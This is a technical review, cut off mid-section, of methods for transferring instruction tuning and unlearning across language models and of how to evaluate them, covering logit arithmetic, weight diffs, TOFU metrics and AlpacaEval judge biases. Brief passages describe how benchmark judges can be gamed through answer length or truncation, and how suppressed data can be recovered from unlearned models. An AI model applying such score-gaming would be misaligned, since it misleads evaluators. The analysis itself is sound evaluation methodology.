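# Evaluating instruction tuning and unlearning transferred across language models: benchmarks, metrics and tests for surface effects

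## What has to be shown when a behaviour change moves between models

Instruction tuning and unlearning change a large language model's behaviour after its main training. Instruction tuning gets the model to carry out requests, and unlearning gets it to behave as if it had never seen certain training data. Developers usually make either change to one model at a time, but some research groups have trained a change once and then applied it to other models. Their evidence is mostly benchmark scores from before and after the change was applied. What those scores show depends on which other models were tested on the same benchmark.

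### The basic terms

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given "The capital of France is", it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. Suppose only three tokens matter, with logits of 6 for "Paris", 4 for "Lyon" and 3 for "a". "Paris" then gets 84% of the probability and "Lyon" 11%. Adding 3 to the logit for "Lyon" after the model has computed it raises the probability of "Lyon" to 72% without changing anything inside the model.

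Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, by continuing to train the finished model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Meta made CodeLlama-7B-Python this way, by training its general model Llama 2 7B (7B stands for seven billion weights) further on code.

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of requests and answers. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of its effect. Asked how much a woman earns from selling her ducks' eggs, an untuned Llama 2 13B answered only "$16", which is wrong. The same model with instruction-tuned behaviour added worked through the problem and got $18.

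*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is the standard example of an unlearning benchmark. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. A model is first fine-tuned on all 200. The unlearning method must then make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (the forget set) and remember the others (the retain set). Because the authors do not exist, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data.

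### Why anyone would reuse a change

The most obvious reason to transfer a behaviour change between models is that some model owners lack the data or computing power to fine-tune their own. *Cross-model Control* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addresses these owners with a method that trains one small add-on model and adds that model's logits to those of several large ones. In the paper's experiments, direct tuning of Llama 2 70B ran out of memory on a server with four graphics processors. Liu and colleagues add that the weights of many commercial models are private, so outsiders cannot fine-tune them in the ordinary way.

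Both reasons still hold, and people keep finding new uses. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) further trains base models on a programming language with almost no training data, then adds the instruction-following ability of an existing sister model, which raised scores by 12% on average. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) transfers an instruction-tuning update from an ordinary model to a diffusion language model, which does not write strictly from left to right.

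The source model is the one trained to make the change, and the receiving model is the one that gets the change without such training. The gain is the receiving model's score with the change minus its score without it. The gain is meaningful only in comparison with other models.

### The comparison models

Liu and colleagues report more of these comparisons than most. Their method, proxy-tuning, subtracts the logits of a small model before tuning from those of the same model after tuning (the expert), and adds the difference to the logits of a larger model. The table gives some of their results in per cent, all with a 7B expert.

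| Test | Receiving model | Untouched | With transfer | Directly tuned | Expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | Llama 2 70B | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Arithmetic word problems | Llama 2 70B | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 23.0 |
| Truthful and informative answers | Llama 2 70B | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 81.3 |
| Writing Python functions | Llama 2 13B | 33.7 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
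| Writing Python functions | Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 68.9 |

An evaluation needs the untouched receiving model's score as a baseline, because otherwise the method gets credit for ability the model already had. On Python, the 70B model scores higher than the 13B model after the transfer, but it gained under 9 points while the 13B model gained 32. In unlearning, the untouched model must also have learned the material, since a method shouldn't get credit for erasing what the model never learned. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, fails this check.

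Without a directly tuned model for comparison, a partial success looks like a full one. An arithmetic score that rises from 9.6 to 32.0 has more than tripled, but it is still about 20 points below what ordinary tuning achieves. Wu and colleagues call their directly tuned models an "upper bound", which is a little too strong as a general description, because Liu and colleagues' transfer beat direct tuning on truthfulness by more than five points.

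The comparison that papers most easily leave out is with the small expert, or the tuned source model, running alone. Without it, a reader would conclude that the combination was worth building even if the smaller model did better by itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge such a case on Python, where the 13B model with transfer scored 65.7 and the 7B expert alone scored 68.9, so a user would have got better programs from the expert alone. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) makes the same comparison and finds that Llama 3.1 8B, steered by a 1B expert, consistently beat both the unsteered 8B model and the expert alone.

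*Cross-model Control* has no row for its add-on model alone, but its main table lets us compare the add-on with direct tuning. The table reports win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's answer to a fixed baseline's. Llama 2 70B with the add-on reached 49.81%, while Llama 2 7B tuned directly on the same data reached 68.18%. An owner of the 70B model may well have other reasons to use it, but the directly tuned model was the better choice on this benchmark at a tenth of the size.

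Unlearning also needs a comparison with a retain-only model, which is the same model trained on the retain set but never on the forget set. Without this comparison, a score of zero on the forget set can be mistaken for perfect unlearning.

### The share of the gap recovered

Researchers often compress three of these scores into one number:

gap recovered = (transferred score − untouched score) / (directly tuned score − untouched score)

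If an untouched model scores 12, the same model with a transferred change scores 42, and a directly tuned copy scores 72, the transfer has recovered 30 of 60 points, or half the gap. Liu and colleagues call this share the "gap closed" and report an average of 88% for Llama 2 70B on instruction tuning. The share varies widely by task. By the figures in the table, it is 97% for open-ended instructions, 53% for arithmetic and 121% for truthfulness, so the surplus on truthfulness helps offset the shortfall on arithmetic in the average.

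The share of the possible gain can't be calculated without a directly tuned model, because that model's gain is the denominator. *Cross-model Control* has no directly tuned version of Llama 2 70B, so the share is unknown for that model, which has the largest gain in the main table (38 points). For the other three models, the formula gives 41% (Llama 2 7B, on which the add-on was trained), 48% (Llama 2 13B) and 36% (Mistral 7B).

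A small denominator does more harm, because the formula still returns a number. If direct tuning moves a score from 60.0 to 60.5, a transferred model that scores 61.5 has recovered 300% of the gap and one that scores 59.0 has recovered -200%, though both results may be noise. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio in another field, runs into this problem, and keeps the percentages out of its main figures. The problem is worse when direct tuning lowers the score. If the score falls from 60 to 58 with direct tuning and to 56 in the transferred model, the two minus signs cancel, and the formula reports twice the damage as 200% recovery.

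The share of the gap recovered also depends on which score counts as zero. Research on strong models that learn from weak ones uses a near-identical formula, called the performance gap recovered. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) measures it from the score of the small tuned model rather than the untouched large one. This choice can reverse the conclusion, as it does for Llama 2 13B on Python, where the transfer recovers 71% of the gap measured from the untouched model but minus 33% measured from the 7B expert. Such a percentage is hard to interpret unless the paper states which scores count as 0% and 100%.

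### Why zero is the wrong target for unlearning

For instruction following, a higher score is better, provided the test measures what it should. For unlearning, the goal is to match a reference model. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines this goal as finding the output distribution p that minimises D(p, p\*), where p\* is the output distribution of a model retrained without the forget set and D is a measure of distance. A method can therefore miss the target by forgetting too little or too much.

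A model that was not trained on the forget set still scores above zero on it. Before Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on their invented authors, its answers about them had a ROUGE score of 0.36 (roughly, the share of a reference answer's words that the output reproduces in the same order), presumably because a good answer repeats much of the question. Fine-tuning raised the score to 0.98. Training on the retained data can also help a model answer questions about the forget set. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) finds that models trained only on TOFU's retained data frequently give correct answers about authors absent from that data, including some answers that are hard to guess, and suggests that the invented authors resemble one another.

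*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports results for unlearning news articles. The original model scored 57.89 on verbatim memorisation and 64.43 on knowledge of the articles, while a model retrained without them scored 20.16 and 31.70. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forget-set text less likely, scored 0 on both. It also scored 0 on the material it should have kept, where the retrained model scored 56.02. This is an extreme case of over-forgetting, which means scoring below a model that never saw the data.

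Cong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error. If the retain-only model gives any set of answers to a question a probability ρ, and an unlearning method forces that probability down to at most α, with α smaller than ρ, then the two models' predictions differ by at least ρ − α. For example, if the retain-only model would give some answer 30% of the time and the method allows it 5% of the time, the error is at least 25 percentage points, even if the output looks safe.

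*Learning What to Forget* (2026) instead defines a forget quality that is ideal only when the model scores zero on the forget set, so a retain-only model that gets a few answers right by inference would fall short. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) does better by adapting the gap-recovered measure, replacing the directly tuned model with the retrained one. But it caps the result at 1, so a model that over-forgets gets the same score as one that matches the retrained model. It also takes absolute values, so it can count a change in the wrong direction as progress. One method in Cong and colleagues' results raised verbatim memorisation from 57.89 to 77.42, which this formula would count as 52% progress.

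Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, discuss several reasonable objections to the retain-only standard. One objection is that retraining a frontier model is too expensive. Another is that a retrained model may make up answers where it lacks evidence, or still give the unwanted answer because the same fact appears elsewhere in permitted data. They reply that these are separate requirements, and that anyone who wants a model not to answer questions on a subject should specify that and test for it. The reply seems right, but it won't reassure someone whose address the model can still reproduce.

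Training a retain-only model is practical on a benchmark like TOFU, because the invented authors are introduced by fine-tuning and the retain-only model takes just one more fine-tuning run. A transfer experiment needs one such model for each receiving model. *Cross-model Control* reports TOFU results for three models but doesn't report a retain-only version of any of them. Its forget-set ROUGE is 0.00 on all three. A model never trained on the invented authors scores 0.36, so 0.00 looks more like over-forgetting than success.

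### Surface effects, suppression and removal

A surface effect is a change in score caused by style, length, format, refusal or broken text rather than by the ability or knowledge the test is meant to measure. The crudest cases come from unlearning. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) shows a model that answers every question with "always always always" and scores 0.00 on each of three forgetting measures, including the truth ratio, which compares the likelihood of wrong and right answers. Yoon and colleagues note that refusing every question can also push ROUGE towards zero. Surface effects are harder to spot in instruction following. Liu and colleagues found that their transfer most influenced reasoning and style tokens, and a judge may reward a model for sounding like an assistant.

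Even a real change in a model's output does not show what information remains in its weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish removal, which takes the influence of data out of a model's weights, from suppression, which keeps content out of its output. Neither guarantees the other. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and retrain, but the model might still generate something very like Spiderman from what it learned elsewhere. Conversely, a filter can block content from the output without changing the weights.

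Ren and colleagues classify methods that work by adding logits as suppression. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, consider the reversibility of such methods an advantage. For privacy it is also a weakness, because anyone with the receiving model's weights can run the model without the added logits and get the old answers back. Whether that matters depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may demand removal, while suppression may be enough to filter harmful knowledge.

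Yoon and colleagues allow the distance from the retrained model to be measured on behaviour alone, but they do not count logit methods as unlearning because these leave the weights unchanged. A receiving model with its add-on could in principle give the same answers as a retain-only model, and so meet the behavioural definition, while the forgotten data remained in the weights. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) finds that even a model whose weights have been altered can pass tests on its output while recoverable traces remain in its internal representations, and recommends comparing those representations with a retrained model's as well.

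## How a change is carried from one model to another

A behaviour change can be carried to another model by adjusting that model's logits as it generates text or by adjusting its weights beforehand. Both methods require the source and receiving models to match in some respect. This requirement limits which models an evaluation can cover and what can be concluded from its scores.

### Adding the logits of small models

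Proxy-tuning, the method of Liu and colleagues, pairs its small tuned expert with an "anti-expert", the same model before tuning. For each possible next token it computes

new logit = large model's logit + expert's logit − anti-expert's logit

Suppose the large model gives tokens A and B logits of 5 and 4, so A gets 73% of the probability. The anti-expert gives both tokens 3, while the expert gives A 2 and B 5. Tuning therefore lowered A's logit by 1 and raised B's by 2. Applying the same changes to the large model makes its logits 4 and 6, so B gets 88%.

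The expert is trained without the large model, so the user can use a pair of small models that someone else has published. But all three models must share a vocabulary, because the method combines their scores for each token. The user also needs access to those scores. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3.5 gave log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so Liu and colleagues limited their GPT-3.5 test to multiple-choice questions about recent news, where only A, B, C and D matter. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, but the test doesn't show how the method would affect GPT-3.5's longer answers.

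The same sum can be written as expert + (large model − anti-expert), which starts from the small tuned model and adds whatever the larger one gained from its size. Liu and colleagues use this form to explain why their 7B code expert did better alone than combined with a 13B model. They suspect that a larger general model adds little once the small one has specialised in code.

Users can also multiply the difference between expert and anti-expert by a strength, α, and scores depend on the value they choose. On a test of misleading questions, Llama 2 13B's answers kept getting more truthful as α increased, but the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4, perhaps because stronger tuning made the model decline to answer more often.

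Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use almost the same sum to make a model forget. They begin with two identical copies of a small model, train one and freeze the other, and add the difference between their logits to those of a large model. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the method can also be written as

new probability ∝ large model's probability × (trained copy's probability / frozen copy's probability)^α

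where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

For example, the TOFU benchmark includes an invented author, Hina Ameen, who writes about geology. Suppose the large model gives "geology" 90% and "mythology" 10%, and training has moved the small copy's probabilities from 80% and 20% to 8% and 92%. The combined system then gives "geology" 57% at α = 0.5, 16% at 1 and 0.4% at 2. In the real experiment, the system produced "geology" at 0.5, "mythology" at 1, and broken text at 2 and 5. At 5, its ROUGE score on the forget set fell below 10, compared with 38.9 for a model retrained without the data, but it was unusable on everything else too.

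Offset unlearning differs from proxy-tuning in how the small model learns. Huang and colleagues compute the training error on the combined prediction, which includes the large model's logits, so the small copy learns to correct that particular model. Their results show that a 7B pair can correct the model it trained with, Llama 2 13B. They don't show whether the same pair would correct a different model, which is what matters for transfer.

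A related method, Unlearning from Logit Difference, needs only one small assistant model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that developers train the assistant to remember the forget set and forget the retain set, then subtract its logits from the large model's. This takes less compute, but it seems an awkward choice for privacy because the finished system includes a second model trained to remember the sensitive data.

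### Cross-model Control

Wu and colleagues designed Cross-model Control (CMC) to work across vocabularies and to need only one extra model at inference. This extra model, called the delta model, has 110 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the source model, Llama 2 7B. During training, both models read the same text and CMC adds their logits. The source model is frozen, so training updates only the delta model.

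For instruction tuning, the training data are 52,000 requests with answers written by GPT-4. For unlearning, Wu and colleagues first train the source model on information about TOFU's invented authors. They then train the delta model to make the combined system less likely to give the forget-set answers and more likely to give the retain-set answers.

To use the delta model with another model, CMC computes

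final logits = LogSoftmax(receiving model's logits) + α × mapped delta logits

LogSoftmax turns logits into the logarithms of probabilities. Wu and colleagues include it because different models' logits have different scales, and they report that leaving it out lowers the win rate by about two points on each of three models. Yet leaving it out should make no difference under their formula, because LogSoftmax subtracts the same number from every logit and the final conversion to probabilities cancels that number out. The two points must come from something outside the formula, such as chance variation between training runs or a decoding setting. If it was chance, other differences of that size on this benchmark deserve little weight.

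When the two vocabularies differ, tokens in one must be mapped to tokens in the other. An older approach matches only identical tokens and leaves the rest unadjusted. Another picks the token with the smallest edit distance, which is the number of letters to insert, delete or replace. This can match words with unrelated meanings, such as "ultimate" and "estimate", which are two edits apart. For "ultimate", CMC first restricts the candidates to tokens that begin with "ultimate" or are prefixes of it, such as "ultimately", "ult" and "u". It then picks the closest by edit distance, "ultimately", which is also two edits away but has a related meaning.

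The match is still rough. After "the", a model should favour "ultimate" over "ultimately", but "ultimate" gets the delta model's adjustment for "ultimately". On Mistral 7B, the prefix rule raised the win rate from 30.19% to 33.29%, a gain not much larger than the unexplained effect of LogSoftmax. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that tokens from languages missing from the delta model's vocabulary get no adjustment.

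Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, used the plain edit-distance rule when guiding models from three other families with a 1.5B Qwen model trained for long reasoning. All three improved at mathematics, one by 25.9 percentage points. A crude mapping can therefore carry a useful change, at least for mathematics. The quality of the mapping may matter more where an exact word decides the answer.

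### How similar the logit shifts are

A delta model trained alongside Llama 2 7B will suit another model only if tuning would have moved that model's logits in much the same way. Wu and colleagues tested this by tuning Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B separately on the same instruction data. They ran the same text through each model before and after tuning and recorded the shift:

shift = LogSoftmax(logits after tuning) − LogSoftmax(logits before tuning)

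They compared shifts using the Sinkhorn divergence, which is roughly the effort needed to rearrange one set of values into another. Over 50 prompts, the average distance between the two Llama models was 0.658. When the second model was instead trained on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the distance was 3.522. For the other two pairs, the distance rose similarly, from 1.046 to 4.760 and from 0.754 to 3.382.

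This is decent evidence that training data leave a recognisable mark on a model's logits, whichever model it is. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses such marks to identify what a model was fine-tuned for, by ranking the tokens whose logits changed most. But these marks are far from enough to show that one model's shift can substitute for another's.

Using GSM8K as the contrast made a large difference likely, because its solutions have an unusual format, with equations in angle brackets and the final answer after four hash signs. A second general instruction dataset would have been a harder test. The text used for the comparison also came from the first model after instruction tuning, so it was the kind of writing that the instruction data teach and GSM8K does not. The study did not include unlearning, though Wu and colleagues go on to use the method for that too.

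A distance of 0.658 is also hard to interpret, because Wu and colleagues didn't tune the same model twice to see how far apart two runs would be, or check whether pairs with smaller distances transfer better. A measure of this type can pair one token's shift with a different token's, and they don't specify whether theirs prevents this.

The measured similarity between two changes also depends on which tokens are compared. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the logit shifts that two update methods produce in the same model, in an example based on one author's writing. The cosine similarity, where 1 means that two shifts point in the same direction, was 0.875 over the ten tokens that the new method raised most and 0.601 over the 50 it raised most. Those ten tokens held over 95% of the probability, so the disagreement may rarely show in ordinary text. It could still matter in unlearning,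 where an attacker may look for an answer among the less likely tokens.

The same shift can have different effects in different models, because models start from different places. Adding 3 to a token's logit raises its probability to 69% if it started at 10%, but only to 17% if it started at 1%. Tuning usually changes a model's predictions much less than they already differ from those of a model of another type. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) finds a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte between a model and its fine-tuned version, compared with 2.2 between models of different types.

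Wu and colleagues' finding may also hold for only some behaviours. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed scores for various kinds of misbehaviour in 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. Even for one kind of misbehaviour, the direction and size of the change can differ between the two model families.

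### Adding weights

The other route changes the receiving model itself:

new weights = receiving model's base weights + (source model's tuned weights − source model's base weights)

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, call the part in brackets a diff vector. They mainly transfer it between versions of the same model, so that a developer who has tuned Llama 3.0 need not repeat the work for Llama 3.1. It can also go from the newer version to the older, for users who prefer the older base model. Instruction following improved greatly in both directions.

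The formula adds numbers position by position, so both models need weight tables of the same shape. *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and requires the same number of layers and attention heads, the same dimensions and the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). But two models of the same shape can still store the same thing in different places. If unit 12 in the source model does the job of unit 40 in the target, the update meant for unit 12 changes the wrong unit.

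Lin and colleagues show how closely related the two models must be. They took five checkpoints (saved states) from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B and tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples. Then they added each checkpoint's diff vector to the other four. The final checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K before any tuning. Adding the diff vector from the checkpoint just before it raised the score to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% from direct tuning. Adding the diff vector from the earliest checkpoint instead lowered the score to 19.6%.

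They conclude that transfer works best when the two models lie in a "linearly connected" region, meaning roughly that a model with weights anywhere on the straight line between them would also work well. The strength of the receiving model also seems to matter. The second checkpoint reached only 26.6% with its predecessor's diff vector, compared with 50.7% with direct tuning. A poor result can therefore mean that the models are too far apart or that the receiving model is too weak to benefit, and a single transfer score isn't enough to determine which.

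The Llama experiments use Llama 3.1 Instruct as the directly tuned comparison. Cao and colleagues note that it had more thorough post-training than Llama 3 Instruct, the source of the diff vector. Part of any gap therefore reflects better training rather than loss in transfer. The OLMo experiment avoids this problem by using the same training data throughout.

According to *Fine-Tune Once, Reuse Across Models*, the same dataset can produce substantially different weight updates in different base models. Different weight changes can still have similar effects on logits, so this doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues. It may also explain why logit methods can cross between model families more easily than plain weight addition.

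### Crossing tokenizers and architectures

Since 2025 researchers have tried to loosen both requirements, the shared vocabulary and the matching weights. For logits, *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* avoids token mapping by having every model predict the next byte (for English text, the next character). After "hypot", for instance, it adds up the probability of all valid continuations that start with "h", as in "hypothesis", and does the same for "e", as in "hypotenuse", and every other byte. Any models with the usual type of tokenizer can then be combined, because they all choose from the same 256 bytes. The paper uses this method to apply the difference between two OLMo 2 1B models to Llama 3.1 8B.

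The conversion reduces accuracy only slightly. On English text, OLMo 2 1B's prediction error was 0.87 bits per character with byte-level prediction and 0.85 with ordinary token prediction. A careful evaluation would still run the unmodified receiving model byte by byte, so that the baseline differs from the transferred system only in the added logits.

For weights, the obstacle is that a layer in one model may be wider than the corresponding layer in another. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, run the same inputs through both models and record the activations, the numbers that pass between layers. They then find the rotations that best line up one model's activations with the other's, and use them to translate the update:

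receiving update = T_out × source update × T_inᵀ

T_in and T_out translate the source layer's inputs and outputs into the receiving model's terms, and ᵀ reverses the translation. Read from right to left, the formula translates an input from the receiving model's terms into the source model's, applies the source's update and translates the result back.

Most of their tests are on image classifiers. Transfer to a wider model raised average accuracy from 58.8% to at most 69.5%, while direct tuning reached 90.4%, so transfer recovered at most about a third of the gap. They also moved updates from a 3-billion-parameter T5 language model to a smaller one, but then trained a new classifier on top before measuring accuracy. Those scores show that the update made the model's internal representations more useful for the task, but not that the model can do the task without that classifier. The one test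 of text generation, on summarisation, gave a 36.5% relative improvement over the unmodified model. This does not show that instruction following or unlearning would transfer.

*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) aligns gradients (which determine how a network's weights change during training) as well as activations, and reports consistently better results than earlier methods. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) needs no data. It projects a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the main model stays frozen, into the weights of a different model, for example from Qwen to Llama. *TiTok* (2025) also transfers what a LoRA adapter has learned, and handles different tokenizers by matching the stretches of text that their tokens cover. However, it trains a new adapter on the receiving model, so its results partly reflect that training.

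*Fine-Tune Once, Reuse Across Models* takes a more theoretical approach, based on Bayes' rule, which combines a prior (what was believed beforehand) with a factor for the new evidence. The same evidence can update a different prior. The paper treats the base model as the prior and fine-tuning as the evidence, then extracts the evidence factor from one model and applies it to another. Its main theorem sets out when such a reusable factor exists. In the ideal case, the prior and the updated beliefs belong to the same exponential family, a class of probability distributions that includes the bell curve. The change can then be transferred by subtracting the old prior's parameters from those of the updated beliefs and adding the new prior's, much as in the diff-vector formula. Real networks only approximate this case, so each transfer still has to be tested.

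### What is under test

A weight transfer produces an ordinary model with new weights, which evaluators can test like any other. A logit method leaves the receiving model's weights unchanged, so evaluators are testing a combined system made up of the receiving model, the small model or models, the token mapping and the value of α. Changing any of these creates a different system, which needs its own test.

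The combination also requires access to the logits. *CBD* (2026) calls such methods "gray-box" and notes that they cannot be used when a provider returns only text. An outside customer of that provider therefore could not reproduce the benchmark result.

Evaluators should also fix α before they see the test results. In Wu and colleagues' trial on 50 prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark, raising α from 1 to 2 increased an undertrained delta model's win rate from 54% to 64%. As they point out, it is useful that adjusting α can compensate for training mistakes. But those 50 prompts are among the 805 in the full benchmark, so choosing the best α this way tunes the system on part of its own test.

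## Scoring instruction following with a judge model

Many requests have no single right answer. Two good packing lists for the same trip may have almost no sentences in common, so a program can't score them against an answer key. Since 2023, researchers have often used a strong language model, called a judge, to score responses. The first version of AlpacaEval, the benchmark Wu and colleagues used for their win rates, cost about $14 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with $300 with human annotators.

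### From an instruction to a win rate

AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions from five earlier datasets. The tested model answers each one, and the benchmark supplies a stored answer from a fixed baseline model. The judge receives the instruction and both answers, in random order, and picks the better answer. In the first version each pick counts as 1 or 0, and identical answers count as half. The second version uses the probability that the judge gives to the tested model's answer being the better one. Either way,

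win rate = 100 × average preference for the tested model over the 805 instructions

For example, preferences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 on four instructions give a win rate of 50%. The baseline also scores 50% against itself.

To check GPT-4 as a judge, AlpacaEval collected four human votes on each of about 650 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time. A single annotator agreed with the majority of the others 65.7% of the time, so by this measure the judge is at least as good as one person. But always choosing the longer answer, regardless of content, gave 62.2% agreement, only seven points below GPT-4.

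Averaging over 805 instructions evens out many of the judge's random errors. AlpacaEval reports a standard error with each score, and for a score of 26.5% it is 1.5 points. A difference of two or three points between two models may therefore be chance. The standard error reflects only how much the verdicts vary from one instruction to the next, not how much the score would change with a second training run or another judge.

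### How the baseline sets the scale

The first version of AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003 as its baseline, an OpenAI model that was already behind GPT-4 when the benchmark came out. The second version replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo. Although neither model changed, GPT-4's win rate fell from 95.3% to 23.6%, and that of Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-tuned model, fell from 26.5% to 2.6%.

There is no fixed conversion between the two scales, because the second version also replaced the judge and its prompt. A transferred model that scores 30% on the first version may be far weaker than one that scores 20% on the second. Wu and colleagues used text-davinci-003 as the baseline, so their win rates are on the older, easier scale.

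### Controlling for length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that answer length strongly affects the score. When they told GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline model, to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise but include all necessary information, its win rate fell to 22.9%. A behaviour change that only lengthens answers could therefore look like a large gain in instruction following.

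Their correction begins with a regression, a formula fitted to the judge's past verdicts:

P(tested answer wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. The three terms are:

- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b, the general advantage of the tested model m over the baseline b.
- **Length:** φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences). The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length counts for less.
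- **Instruction:** (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x, where γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline and the ψ values allow for models that do better or worse on difficult instructions.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties from all the models on the leaderboard, then fit the other numbers for each model separately. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length difference to zero, keep the model and instruction terms as fitted, and average the resulting probabilities. Suppose that on some instruction the model term is −0.4, the length term is +0.8 and the instruction term is zero. The judge would prefer the model's answer 60% of the time, but the length-controlled figure is 40%.

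The corrected result is a prediction of what the judge would have preferred if the answers had been equally long, since it isn't given new answers of equal length to compare. The table shows how much instructions to be brief or detailed still affect the corrected result. All figures are win rates in per cent.

| Model and type of win rate | Told to be concise | Normal | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
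| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), raw | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), length-controlled | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

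The correction works almost perfectly for Mixtral and much less well for the last two models. The score of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 still varies by 12 points, down from 14. Dubois and colleagues report that the average variation fell from 25% to 10%, but they measure variation relative to the score, and the correction also raised most scores.

Some of the remaining variation may be justified, since a detailed answer can be more useful. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which is the amount of information in the answer and does depend on length. Its experiments indicate that length affects the judge through information mass. If so, holding length constant removes credit for useful content as well as for padding.

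Controlling for length changed the rankings considerably. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. A version of Mistral tuned on preference data, whose answers were longer than the baseline's, fell eight. Most of the largest losses were among open models trained on human or automated preferences, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

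With length control, AlpacaEval's ranking also agrees better with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for one. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is probably real but not certain (p = 0.07), and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena voters may themselves reward surface features.

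A developer can also exploit length control by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving only the best ones whole, because the regression can then attribute the losses to shortness. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, length control raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length effects lowered it to 12.2%, more than three times the raw figure. Evaluators would do well to report average answer length and both the raw and length-controlled win rates, because length control could accidentally favor a transferred change that makes a model stop too early. However, *alpaca eval*, the version of the benchmark in the EvalScope evaluation toolkit, gives only the raw win rate.

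### Position, style and family

Judges also tend to favour whichever answer comes first. Randomising the order deals with this well, because over hundreds of instructions each model's answer comes first about equally often.

Style is harder to correct for. AlpacaEval's first GPT-4 judge chose the answer with a list 69% of the time when the other answer had none, and the developers noticed that judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy. An evaluator could add a term for lists to the regression, as Dubois and colleagues suggest, but this works only for biases that are already identified and measurable. Human votes are an imperfect check, since AlpacaEval's annotators also preferred lists (61%) and longer answers (64%).

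A judge may also favour its own answers. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave it 28.2%. Mistral Large also scored the other models generously, so self-preference explains only part of the difference. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, which is reassuring, but the models differed enough in quality that a moderate bias might not have changed the ranking.

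For transferred instruction tuning, the more worrying bias is towards models trained on the judge's outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, then had the three models that wrote the answers judge the trained copies against one another.

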